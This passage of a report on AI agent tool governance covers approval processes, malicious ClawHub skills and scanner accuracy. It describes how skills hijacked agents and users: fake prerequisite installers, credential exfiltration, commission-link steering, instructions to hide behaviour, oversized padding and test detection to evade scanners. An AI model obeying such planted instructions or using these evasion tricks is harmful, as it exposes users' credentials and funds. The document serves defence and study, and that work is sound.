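| Cycode | Cycode | Organisations with visibility of their AI use | 19% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | The company behind the post | Companies with AI tools that bypassed procurement | 70% |
| Stacklok | Stacklok | MCP servers at one company | About 30, against four or five expected |

Only Reco and Stacklok mention MCP servers in these figures. The others are mostly about AI tools in general, and an employee who pastes text into a personal chatbot account hasn't connected anything to an agent. Reco's percentage also gives every tool the same weight, however many people use it. If a thousand employees used one approved assistant and ten of them each tried a different browser extension, 10 of the company's 11 AI tools, or 91%, would count as ungoverned.

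Harness's wording is also ambiguous. Harness and ITPro assume that developers who don't use IT-approved tools are using unapproved ones, but some may work without AI or have no approved tool to choose. Okta contrasts its 52% with the 90% of executives who are confident in their visibility into AI tools, and calls the executives overconfident. They may be, but a company can know about a tool it hasn't approved.

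The figures are weakest as evidence about delay, because none of the published results relate the use of unapproved tools to the length of the wait for approval. Stacklok says the company with 30 servers had no catalogue and no policy for them, so its developers had no approval process to bypass. According to Cycode, 52% of organisations have no central framework for adopting AI. In such organisations, an unapproved tool may only show that nobody had set up a way to approve one.

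### Whether outside approval prevents failures

Bypassing review matters more if the review would have caught something. The most cited evidence on this comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group at Google Cloud that studies how companies build and release software. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* report, DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people, most of them engineers or managers, and sorted them into four performance groups by how often they released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after an incident, and what share of their changes failed.

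Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group if their organisation required a senior manager or an external body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for its hypothesis that more approvals slow releases, so that teams release larger batches less often and more of those releases fail. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process, and were confident of getting changes through it in good time, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

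DORA's definition of performance includes speed, which makes the 2.6 figure less striking. The typical respondent in the lowest group took between one and six months to get a finished change to users. An approval process that takes weeks would push a team towards that group even if its software never failed. The finding about failed changes is more useful for judging whether review works.

The causation could also be reversed, since DORA itself observes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong. Troubled teams would then be more likely to have heavy processes even if the processes did no harm. The survey covered a single point in time, and the analysis relies on correlations. DORA recruited through its own and its sponsors' contacts and asked people to pass the survey on, so the sample favours organisations that already knew its methods. The lowest group had only about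 120 people, or 12% of respondents.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to an advisory board did not correlate with availability, business results or the rate of failed changes. But effective change management had one of the strongest correlations with availability in Forrester's research, so the problem may be sending low-risk changes to a board.

Boards also reject few changes. According to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority studied about a million changes to live systems and found that boards approved more than 90% of major ones, and that some firms rejected no changes in 2019. A board with a high approval rate may still be useful, because teams may prepare better or hold back their worst ideas when they expect a review. To judge a board, a company should look at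 what reviewers changed before approval as well as what they rejected.

These findings cover releases of a company's own software, where a failed change is one that degrades service. An email tool that quietly copied messages to its publisher wouldn't count as a failure, because service would continue as normal. So the findings can't show that security review of third-party tools is pointless, but they do suggest that slow approval carries a risk. A team that expects to wait three weeks has a reason to request every tool on a server, with write access, to avoid a second request. That would be the equivalent of DORA's large batches, and it would give the agent more power than the job requires.

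### When making things easier causes harm

According to the Cloud Security Alliance post, slow procurement and "frictionless onboarding" both contribute to the use of unapproved AI tools. If so, a company that only speeds up procurement could end up adopting more tools with less thought about each.

One-click installation can remove the step where a developer would have looked at the permissions being granted. Someone who sets up an issue tracker server by hand may have to create an access token and select its permissions, and might wonder why a tool for searching issues needs permission to delete them. If an installer requests a standard set of permissions that includes deletion, the developer may accept it without noticing.

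Hard setup doesn't reliably make people inspect what they install, either. A developer can find the right version of Python for a server without learning anything about its publisher, and Bedor notes that MCP has no check on where a server came from. Bedor also says that adding MCP servers involves editing configuration files, which puts them out of reach of non-technical users. This may protect some people who would struggle to judge a tool, but it also keeps them from harmless tools, and it doesn't stop a skilled developer in a hurry from adding a server without checking it.

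Waiting for approval can prevent harm if others find a flaw in the meantime. For example, a publisher might release a malicious version of a tool, and users might report it within a week. A company whose approval takes ten days will avoid that version, provided someone checks for reports before approving the tool. A team may also discover while waiting that it doesn't need the tool.

These are reasons to keep a short pause that gives the developer useful information. A single screen could list the publisher, the permissions and the data involved, though people who see such screens too often may stop reading them. Repeated forms and broken installers also delay developers, but without the same benefit.

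### The missing evidence

The argument that slow approval causes developers to use agent tools without approval rests mostly on analogy. The interview studies were about passwords, logins and memory sticks, DORA studied software releases, and the vendors counted tools without comparing faster and slower approval processes.

A large company could supply better evidence by speeding up approval for its teams in random order. With 60 teams, for example, ten could move each month from the existing queue to a promised decision within one working day. The company would add enough reviewers to meet that promise without changing its standards. Throughout the study, a program on every developer's laptop would list the agent's MCP servers and skills, along with any scripts that use company credentials. If delay causes developers to bypass approval, unregistered tools per developer should fall in the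 teams that have moved, relative to those still waiting.

The researchers would also need to count abandoned requests, since unregistered tools could become rarer either because people register them or because people give up on them. They should also examine what the unregistered tools do, because bypassing approval for a harmless documentation search matters much less than bypassing it for an email tool. Developers who know about the scan may hide what they use or avoid unapproved tools. That would lower the counts in every team and might make a real difference between teams hard to detect.

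A second experiment could test one-click installation. Half the developers would install tools with one click, and the other half would first see a page listing each tool's publisher and permissions. The company would include a harmless decoy tool whose requested permissions go far beyond what its stated purpose requires, then compare how many developers in each group install it.

### Ways to cut wasted time

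A company can fix things that give the reviewer no information without waiting for such a study. It can start by having software fill in the request form with the server's name, version, address and tool definitions, leaving the developer to explain what the tool is for, which functions the agent needs and what data it will handle. A second team that wants the same server should only have to state what it will do differently. Templates for building servers, like the one at Cloudflare, save time in the same way.

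Developers can also run checks before they submit a request. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends finding problems automatically as soon as possible after a change. For an MCP server, one command could confirm that it starts with only the environment variables the harness provides, that its configuration entry is complete, and that the file contains no passwords. The developer would fix a fault in minutes instead of hearing about it after a week in the queue. A request that passes these checks would still need review. Because starting an unknown server runs its code, the command should start it in a container with no company credentials.

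Reviewers should state how long they will take, perhaps one working day for a light review and five for a standard one. If perceived burden matters more than measured burden, as the compliance budget research suggests, developers may be more willing to wait when they know what day to expect an answer. When reviewers miss the deadline, the request should go to a named manager. Approving it automatically would admit tools with the least scrutiny when reviewers are busiest.

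DORA suggests measuring how long changes wait for outside approval and breaking the results down by risk. It also advises making the regular process fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies. This could remove a common excuse for bypassing the process, though DORA's evidence comes from software releases, not agent tools.

A provisional tier would let developers start using a tool as soon as they request it. The tool would run only in a sandbox with invented data, and the permission would expire after perhaps 30 days unless reviewers approved the tool. Without an expiry date, provisional tools could accumulate until nobody remembered who had requested them. This tier won't help much when developers need real data to tell whether a tool works, so reviewers would still need to decide quickly.

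Some developers will still connect tools without asking. When the harness finds a low-risk server that isn't in the catalogue, it could show a notice with a link to a partly completed registration form and the name of any approved tool that does the same job. Servers that can send data out or change company systems would stay blocked until someone reviews them. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend using workarounds to identify where security doesn't fit the work. Employees in their study were willing to report problems, but eight said their reports seemed to go unnoticed.

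The notice will only work if people who follow the link get an answer and the company doesn't punish them for having tried the tool. Line managers need to know about the form too, since they may hear about an unapproved tool long before the security team does. If thirty developers register the same server in a week, the reviewers should probably examine it next.

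## Marketplaces that publish first and check afterwards

A developer who doesn't wait for internal review of a tool can often find a substitute on a public marketplace. Some marketplaces let almost anyone publish tools immediately, then check for malicious ones later. Security researchers have closely studied one of these, ClawHub, the skill marketplace for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, where it can execute commands, change files and use the network.

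### ClawHub's first months

At the start of February 2026, ClawHub's only restriction on who could upload a skill was that the publisher needed a GitHub account at least one week old, according to The Hacker News (2026). An attacker could therefore open an account and upload a skill a week later.

The security company Koi then audited all 2,857 skills on the site. An OpenClaw agent did much of the analysis, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked each finding. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to come from one campaign that Koi also named ClawHavoc.

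Most of the campaign's skills posed as things people search for, such as cryptocurrency wallets and YouTube summarisers. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it. The skills' professional-looking documentation told users to install a "prerequisite" first. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside, and run the program it contained. Mac users had to paste a command into their terminal. Part of the command was encoded, which hid that it fetched a program from the attacker's server. That program, Atomic Stealer, copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to other computers.

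The skills themselves therefore contained almost no harmful code. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes one, "Yahoo Finance", that none of the many antivirus engines VirusTotal runs flagged, because the harmful part was a setup instruction in ordinary text. A language model that read the whole skill detected it. VirusTotal also traced 314 malicious skills to one ClawHub account. The malware it recovered is identical to files on Koi's list, so that account probably published most of ClawHavoc.

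The other six malicious skills used different methods. Two were prediction-market tools whose search code appeared to work, but a command about 180 lines into it gave the attacker control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. Another, `rankaj`, posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's credentials file to an outside address.

By 16 February, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, although their share had fallen from about 12% to about 8%. Some of the new malicious skills were disguised as security scanners.

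OpenClaw added a way to report skills and brought in two scanners, VirusTotal and ClawScan, to block downloads of skills they flagged as malicious. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked.

Two of the five claimed to help users of the trading site TradingView and used the same prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third, `omnicogg`, had its malicious command at the start of a file, followed by 22 MB of padding that made the file too large for many scanners. The security company JFrog had exposed this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

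The last two made money without installing malware. `money-radar` offered advice on banks and brokerages. Before each answer, it had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site and told it to always use links that earned the publisher a commission. `letssendit` had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could buy a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

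After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined or how many the scanners had blocked, so its five cases can't show how often the scanners fail. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against such skills, including a product from Koi. But Unit 42 published technical details that others can check, and OpenClaw acted on all five reports.

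### Why the counts range from 26.1% to 0.16%

Two academic studies covered many more skills than ClawHub had at the time of Koi's audit. Both used the same two community sites, which index skills from public GitHub repositories without reviewing them.

For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132. They used software to search these for signs of 14 kinds of vulnerability and a language model to judge the candidates. They found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 skills, or 26.1%. They estimate that the true share is between 23% and 30%, a range that partly reflects variation in the model's verdicts from run to run.

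The researchers define "vulnerability" broadly, to include deliberate malice, careless code and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intended it. A skill can count as vulnerable only because it doesn't specify exact versions of the software it depends on. They rated 5.2% of skills as high severity and say the patterns in those skills strongly suggest malicious intent.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for malicious behaviour more directly. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026, and a search for suspicious patterns flagged 4,287 of them. They ran each flagged skill in an isolated container with fake credentials and watched whether it sent the credentials out, contacted undocumented addresses, ran hidden code or tried to gain extra privileges. At least one of these warning signs appeared in 762 skills. Two researchers independently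 read the logs and code of those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with security functions, such as password managers.

| Study | Skills | What a skill had to do to count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Contain at least one weakness or risky pattern | 26.1% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Contain a high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
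| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Match a suspicious pattern | 4.4% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Behave maliciously when run, as confirmed by two people | 0.16% |
| Koi | 2,857 | Be malicious in the judgement of Koi's agent and researcher | 11.9% |

A skill can belong to one of these categories and not another. For example, an honest weather skill might read the user's access key and send it to a weather service, while `rankaj` read a file of keys and sent it to a stranger. A pattern search could flag both, because both read a secret and send it over the internet. Only the destination shows which one is malicious. The honest skill might still be vulnerable, for instance if it sent the key without encryption.

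The results also depend on which patterns are on a study's list. The first study classified 26.1% of skills as vulnerable and the second flagged only 4.4%, though they searched the same sites a month apart. The second study's list leaves out unpinned software versions, which were the most common weakness in a categorised sample from the first.

The 0.16% is a lower bound, because the researchers stopped each run after 60 seconds. They later examined 413 of the flagged skills they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the full set of unconfirmed skills would contain about 80 more. Another 93.2% of the 413 contained triggers that hadn't fired during the test, and the study doesn't establish how many of those would have done harm. The researchers also didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

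Koi's 11.9% is much higher mainly because of one campaign, ClawHavoc. Without its 335 skills, Koi would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. A single actor was also responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. These rates therefore depend heavily on how many copies one attacker uploads, and a marketplace could lower its rate by limiting how much a new account can publish. The rates also count every skill equally, however many people installed it, so they don't measure how likely a user's next installation is to be malicious.

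### Publishing rules at five marketplaces

| Marketplace | What the operator checks | When | Who checks | What is left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | Whether the publisher controls the name it uses | Before listing | Software; maintainers can remove malware later | Judging the code, or finding someone who has |
| Anthropic's connector directory | Compliance with Anthropic's policy; for some servers, whether each tool works | Policy scan at submission; tests for some | Software, and reviewers for some | Judging whether the server is secure |
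| Anthropic's community plugins | Safety | On submission and in repeated scans | Software | Reading the source code |
| ClawHub | Signs of malicious files or instructions | After upload | VirusTotal, ClawScan and NVIDIA's tool | Reading the scan results and the skill |
| DeepSeek's planned plugin store | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | For now, everything |

The official MCP registry lists servers but doesn't host their code. Publishers must use GitHub or a web domain to prove that they control a namespace, the part of a server's name that identifies who published it. This makes it harder to impersonate another publisher, but attackers can still list malware under namespaces of their own. The registry's *Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and otherwise leave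 moderation to the sites that host the code and to other registries that select from the list. According to Socket, a software security company, the registry's planners chose from the start to leave source code to those hosts. Someone who finds a malicious server should report it to the host first and then to the registry.

Anthropic runs a directory of MCP servers, which it calls connectors. Anyone on a paid plan can submit one by giving the remote server's web address, describing what it does and confirming that they have tested every tool. Anthropic scans the submission automatically and, by default, lists it as a "Community" connector. According to Anthropic's *Connector review criteria*, listings that seem highly useful may go on to "Verified" review, in which people test each tool. People therefore test the connectors that seem most useful, which may not be the riskiest. Anthropic also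 warns that "Verification isn't a security audit", and its submission form doesn't ask for the server's code.

The limits of the automatic scan matter because Claude uses the author's labels to decide when to ask for permission. It can run a tool marked as read-only without asking each time, but it always asks before running one marked as destructive. These rules apply to both Community and Verified connectors. If the scan missed a tool falsely marked as read-only, Claude could use it to make changes without asking the user.

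Anthropic applies one policy to connectors, skills and plugins. A tool's description must match what it does, and people must be able to read its instructions. Tools may not transfer money, carry advertising or tell Claude to fetch further behavioural instructions from elsewhere. The written policy is much stricter than the MCP registry's, but listing depends mostly on automated checks. Anthropic says it scans community plugins for safety but does not audit them line by line, and it tells users to review the source code before installing. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026), citing Tech Times, reports that plugins can earn a Verified badge by passing a stricter human review.

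ClawHub shows users a report on each skill, which can be more useful than a simple pass. In one report, it warns that the skill's text resembles an attempt to override the agent's instructions. It also gives the skill the lowest installation risk, because the skill contains no code to install and ClawHub treats downloading any program the skill recommends as the user's own choice. But ClawHavoc worked by persuading users to download a program, so the installation rating alone could mislead them.

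DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released an open-source agent called DeepSeek Harness in August 2026. IT之家's *DeepSeek Harness*, a Chinese news report on the company's announcement, says that third parties have made about 35,000 plugins and that about 60% of active users have made or installed at least one. When Koi audited ClawHub, it hosted fewer than a tenth as many skills as DeepSeek Harness has plugins. DeepSeek plans an official store and better plugin security, but it has published no review rules, and Exame's *DeepSeek Harness chega a 1,54 milhão de usuários por dia* (2026) says the store has no launch date. When the store opens, DeepSeek will have to decide whether to admit the existing plugins at once or check them first.

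### Who gets Anthropic's malware scan

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic checks add-ons for malware only for customers on its Enterprise plan. That plan requires at least 20 seats, but teams as small as two can use the add-ons.

The report is right about skills and plugins that a company's own staff upload. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, Enterprise customers can have Claude examine third-party skills and plugins whenever someone uploads or edits one. Most scans take one to two minutes. If Claude can't fully verify an item, users see a warning but can continue. If Claude detects malicious content, it blocks the item unless an owner or an authorised administrator allows that version.

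But Anthropic also scans the community plugins in its public directory, whatever plan their users are on, so the report is too broad if it means that nobody else benefits from scanning. Anthropic doesn't say whether this scan is the same as the Enterprise one. A ten-person company therefore gets some protection when it installs a listed plugin, but none when an employee uploads a skill from another website. For those uploads, Anthropic advises using trusted sources and auditing everything else. Novaknown points out that administrators on the smaller Team plan can't open the files of skills that their employees create, which makes an audit difficult.

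The Enterprise scan doesn't cover MCP servers, or skills that were in the organisation before someone turned it on. It also isn't available to organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, though they may hold some of the most sensitive data. According to Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, skills uploaded through the company's programming interface aren't scanned either. By contrast, Novaknown reports that Microsoft scans every extension in its VS Code editor's marketplace for free.

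### The case for open publishing

ClawHub gained about 7,800 skills in the two weeks after Koi's audit. The experts who labelled skills for Liu, Wang and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each. At that pace, reading every new ClawHub skill once would have taken between 25 and 50 full-time reviewers, and a volunteer project is unlikely to have that many. With too few reviewers, a backlog would have delayed useful skills as well as malicious ones.

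Prior review can also reduce variety, since many public tools come from individuals. Anthropic's policy asks developers for a support contact, documentation and a test account with sample data. A software company can supply these easily, but someone who wrote a tool for their own use may not bother, so others who need the tool would have to build it themselves.

An operator that decides what to publish can also exclude its rivals. Anthropic doesn't let listed software extract data from Claude's memory or a user's chat history. This protects privacy, but it would also stop a competing assistant from using a listed connector to import a customer's past conversations. Anthropic also bans tools that transfer money, which excludes honest payment companies as well as thieves. These effects don't show that Anthropic has used its rules against a competitor. Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ* says that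 listing is free and that every submission goes through the same review.

Anthropic's power here is limited, because Claude users can connect a server that isn't in the directory by entering its address. A publisher that loses its listing is still less visible, since Claude suggests directory connectors during conversations. The MCP registry avoids much of this problem by keeping its own list open and letting others publish selections from it, such as a company's catalogue. A publisher that one reviewer rejects can then still reach users through another.

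### Harms that prior review would have stopped

The main argument for checking first is that removal can come too late. Once Atomic Stealer has copied someone's passwords, deleting the skill from ClawHub doesn't undo the theft. Removal can also be slow. `omnicogg` stayed online for about two months after JFrog exposed it.

A reviewer who read each skill before publication would almost certainly have rejected the ClawHavoc skills. Their instructions were to run a program from a stranger's archive or paste an encoded command, which is suspicious even to someone who doesn't understand the malware. The reviewer would have caught the two TradingView skills for the same reason, and would have seen the malicious command in `omnicogg` on opening the padded file, because it was at the top. So prior review would probably have stopped at least 338 of the 346 malicious skills in Koi's first count and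 Unit 42's findings.

A careful reader should also have caught four of the other eight. Three of these four told users to run a fake login program, and the fourth, `rankaj`, was short and its theft was plain in the code. But a reviewer who read only the setup steps of the two prediction-market tools would have missed the command hidden in their search function.

For `money-radar` and `letssendit`, the marketplace's policy would have mattered as much as the reviewer's skill. Commission links aren't malware, so a reviewer with no rule against them might have let `money-radar` through. Its publisher could also have changed the product list after approval. Anthropic's bans on advertising and money transfers would cover both skills. The bans would also exclude some legitimate comparison and payment tools, so a marketplace that wanted to allow them would need reviewers who could recognise a financial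 scheme.

A marketplace could stop many of these attacks without a person reading everything. It could keep each upload hidden until every scanner had returned a verdict, and refuse any file too large to scan. It could let a new account publish only a few skills until someone had read its first, which would have slowed the account that published 314 malicious skills. People could then read only the skills the scanners flagged. If scanners had flagged 4.4% of the skills ClawHub gained in those two weeks, one or two full-time reviewers could have read them all. If they had flagged 26.1%, the marketplace would have needed between 6 and 13 reviewers.

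## Examining a tool before it is admitted

Even with marketplace checks, a company has to decide for itself whether to trust a tool. Suppose a developer requests a public skill that labels new issues in the company's tracker. The reviewer can start with the checks that take the least effort, which may be enough to approve or reject the skill before anyone runs it.

### Identify the publisher and source

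The reviewer first finds out who published the skill and where its files are stored. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from GitHub and the marketplaces ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. ClawHub distributes its own copies, but the command-line tools of the other two marketplaces download files from the GitHub repository that each listing points to. If the repository's owner has changed their account name, someone else may be able to register the old name and supply different files. The researchers found 121 listed skills exposed to this risk, one of which users had downloaded 2,032 times.

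Knowing the publisher also helps a reviewer connect one bad tool to others. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected for *MalSkillBench*. But a familiar name doesn't show that a skill is harmless, because an attacker may have taken over the account.

A tool's popularity is also weak evidence that it is safe. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of popular ClawHub skills failed its automated audit. With a failure rate that high, the audit may be too strict, but the result gives no reason to treat downloads as a sign of safety.

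### Read the instructions as text the agent will obey

Next, the reviewer reads `SKILL.md` and every file it refers to, asking what an agent with the company's credentials would do if it followed each sentence. For an MCP server, the reviewer reads the tool definitions in the same way. Li and colleagues point out that skills have no boundary between instructions and data, so an agent may treat anything in the file as a command. The reviewer should open the raw file instead of a formatted preview, because the agent works from the raw text.

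Reading a skill before admitting it can expose the most common attack, a fake prerequisite. ClawHavoc used this trick, as did 607 of the 703 real malicious skills. Reading can also expose attempts to control the agent. One skill for building mobile apps included instructions for the agent to give a fixed reply and explain nothing, which have no plausible connection to building apps.

Reading a skill's instructions can't show whether its scripts do what the text describes. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of skills that leak credentials, in which 76.3% of cases required analysing the description and the code together.

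### Compare permissions with the stated purpose

The labelling skill needs to read issues and change their labels. It doesn't need to delete issues or read the developer's SSH keys, which are files used to log in to other computers. The reviewer should reject or remove any permission the skill doesn't need for its purpose.

A reviewer often has to work out which permissions a skill needs first, because the skills standard doesn't require its author to make a binding statement of them. Li and colleagues argue that without such a statement, nobody can tell whether a sandbox confines the skill adequately.

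SkillProbe automates part of the comparison. It describes each capability as a resource paired with a level of access, such as "issues, write". It then lists the capabilities in the documentation and those in the code. Any that appear only in the code are undocumented. Guo, Chen and colleagues cite a study of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13% had undocumented high-risk operations.

A match between the two sets isn't enough, because a skill could openly document access it doesn't need. The comparison also can't reveal misuse of a justified permission. An email tool has to read email, so its permissions look the same whether or not it also sends copies to its publisher.

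### Inspect the code and dependencies

Many skills contain no scripts, so reviewing them mostly means reading their instructions. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub skills but in only 12% to 16% of skills from their other sources.

If a tool includes code, the reviewer looks for places where it reads files, uses credentials, starts programs or contacts the internet, and traces how data moves between them. The reviewer also lists the outside packages that the code installs and checks whether their versions are pinned. Reviewing the code can reveal behaviour missing from the instructions. For example, the setup script of the `project-init` skill added a hook to Claude Code's settings that downloaded and ran the attacker's code in every later session, even if the user never opened the skill again.

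Outsiders can't run static checks like these on a tool they can reach only as a remote service, as Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *MalTool*. A reviewer also can't approve code that a tool will download later, because nobody knows what that code will contain.

### Run the tool in isolation

The reviewer then has an agent use the skill in a container with invented data and decoy credentials, while software records the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. Two earlier large studies ran only the skills that another analysis had picked out, according to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026). A company that receives a few requests a week can run every requested skill, including those whose text raised no suspicion.

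*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, a research system for monitored execution. When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, the system returns a marker instead of the contents. It then tracks the marker through other files, programs and the text the agent writes. The system flags a skill if marked data reaches an address outside an approved list, if the skill writes outside permitted folders, or if it installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

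The tracking matters because many harmless skills also read credentials and use the internet. With it switched off, SkillDetonate caught almost as many attacks, but its false alarm rate rose from 2% to 16%.

A test run can reveal only what happens during that run. Most of the real malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed did no harm in the test because the agent read the dangerous instruction but didn't follow it. Others needed a server, key or account that the sandbox lacked. A malicious skill may also behave harmlessly if it detects that it is being tested. The reviewer should therefore check whether the run used the skill's main functions and, if not, repeat the run with different requests.

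### Record the decision and the exact version

If the company admits the skill, the catalogue entry should identify the exact files that the reviewer examined. A version number isn't enough, since a publisher may change the files without changing it. The reviewer can add a hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone edits them. The entry should also state the source, the permissions granted, the scanners and settings used, which functions the test run covered, and who made the decision.

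Recording a hash of an approved skill lets anyone check later whether the skill in use is the one the company approved, but not whether the decision was right. For a remote server, the company can record only the address, the tool definitions and the date, because it can't see the code to hash it.

### How scanners reach a verdict

Scanners can automate much of the inspection. A rule-based scanner searches for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program, and reports which rule matched. But the rules use little context, so the scanner may flag a harmless weather skill as well as the malicious `rankaj`. In a test by Truong-Le and colleagues, Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor averaged 11.7 alerts per harmless skill and 6.3 per malicious one.

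One way to review a skill is to give a language model its instructions and code together and ask whether they seem malicious. The model can recognise a dangerous request that matches no rule. But it can also mistake an ordinary installation step for an attack, and the skill's text may contain instructions meant to mislead the model.

Plain language is harder to scan than code because the same sentence can be harmless in one skill and harmful in another. "Send the issue history to this address" makes sense in a backup skill but not in one that only labels issues. Harmless skills also contain instructions about what role an agent should play and how it should respond, so a scanner can't flag every such instruction. Guo, Jia and colleagues found that Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model, detected 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of attacks in instructions. It detected only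 35.8% of the skills that put biased or false content into an agent's answers. Monitoring these skills while they run may not expose them either, because an agent can recommend the wrong product without opening an unusual file or contacting a strange address.

### What the accuracy tests measured

Guo, Jia and colleagues ran 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. These six show the range:

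| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, static | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

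The scanners that caught the most attacks also raised many false alarms. Sentry, the strongest scanner, caught 97.6% of attacks in instructions, and its main weakness was that it flagged 937 harmless skills. These detailed results don't support the paper's abstract, which describes the strongest scanner as collapsing on such attacks.

A language model generated most of the malicious skills in this test, and the researchers kept only those whose attacks worked in a trial run. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether attacks in instructions had worked. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner also used GPT-5.4-mini in the test, which may have made these attacks easier for them to recognise.

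The choice of test skills can change the ranking. On the 703 real malicious skills alone, VirusTotal caught 87.9%, because most of them delivered ordinary malware that antivirus engines recognise. It caught only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials by other means.

Results for Cisco's scanner without a language model vary even more. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a detection, and the scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted only high or critical alerts and scanned only each skill's main instructions, and the scanner caught 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of harmless ones. The settings matter so much that a company can't predict a scanner's performance from its name and a published accuracy figure.

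Wang and colleagues also tested how well simple classifiers recognise malicious text in skills from unfamiliar sources. They combined 13 public collections into a set of 9,740 skills. When training and test skills came from the same collections, the best classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless skills. On collections it hadn't seen, it still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of harmless ones, because it had partly learned to classify unfamiliar writing as malicious.

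A developer's own test can fail to reveal this problem. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), the scanner SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones, which were artificial examples written to contain no malicious behaviour. When Wang and colleagues tested SkillFortify on unfamiliar collections, it caught 25.3% of malicious skills and flagged 49.9% of harmless ones, but it had access only to the main instructions.

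Evidence from a test run seems to help most in detecting malicious skills. Truong-Le and colleagues gave the same language-model system different evidence about 140 skills, 80 of them malicious. With only the skills' contents, it caught 54 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. When the researchers added records from a sandbox run, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged five. When they also added rule-based findings, it caught 68 and wrongly flagged five. The study was small, and nobody had independently checked some of the supposedly harmless skills.

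SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of 450 synthetic attacks and an average of 87.3% across three versions of 622 real malicious skills. It wrongly flagged three of 150 harmless samples (2%). Those samples were 50 skills in three versions each, all from the synthetic benchmark, so the false-alarm rate on real marketplace skills is unknown. The researchers left out 81 real malicious skills whose attacks they couldn't reproduce in their sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed them all, its detection rate on real skills would have been about 77%.

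SkillDetonate took about two and a half minutes per skill, which is acceptable for a check before admission. Static scans are faster, but Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that disguised skills often pass them. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend using static scanning as a quick first filter, but not as the basis for trusting a skill.

### Flagged skills that look harmless in context

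A skill that reads cloud passwords may look alarming by itself but make sense in the repository of a program that manages cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how much this context matters. They first found that scanners rarely agreed on which skills to flag. Of the 27,111 skills that all five scanners examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

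The researchers then selected skills that both Cisco's scanner and a reviewer based on GPT-5.3 had rated as risky. They paired each skill with the GitHub repository that contained it and drew a random sample, which had 2,887 pairs after failed downloads were excluded. A language model read excerpts from each skill, the project's introduction and up to three other files, then assessed whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself seemed malicious. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

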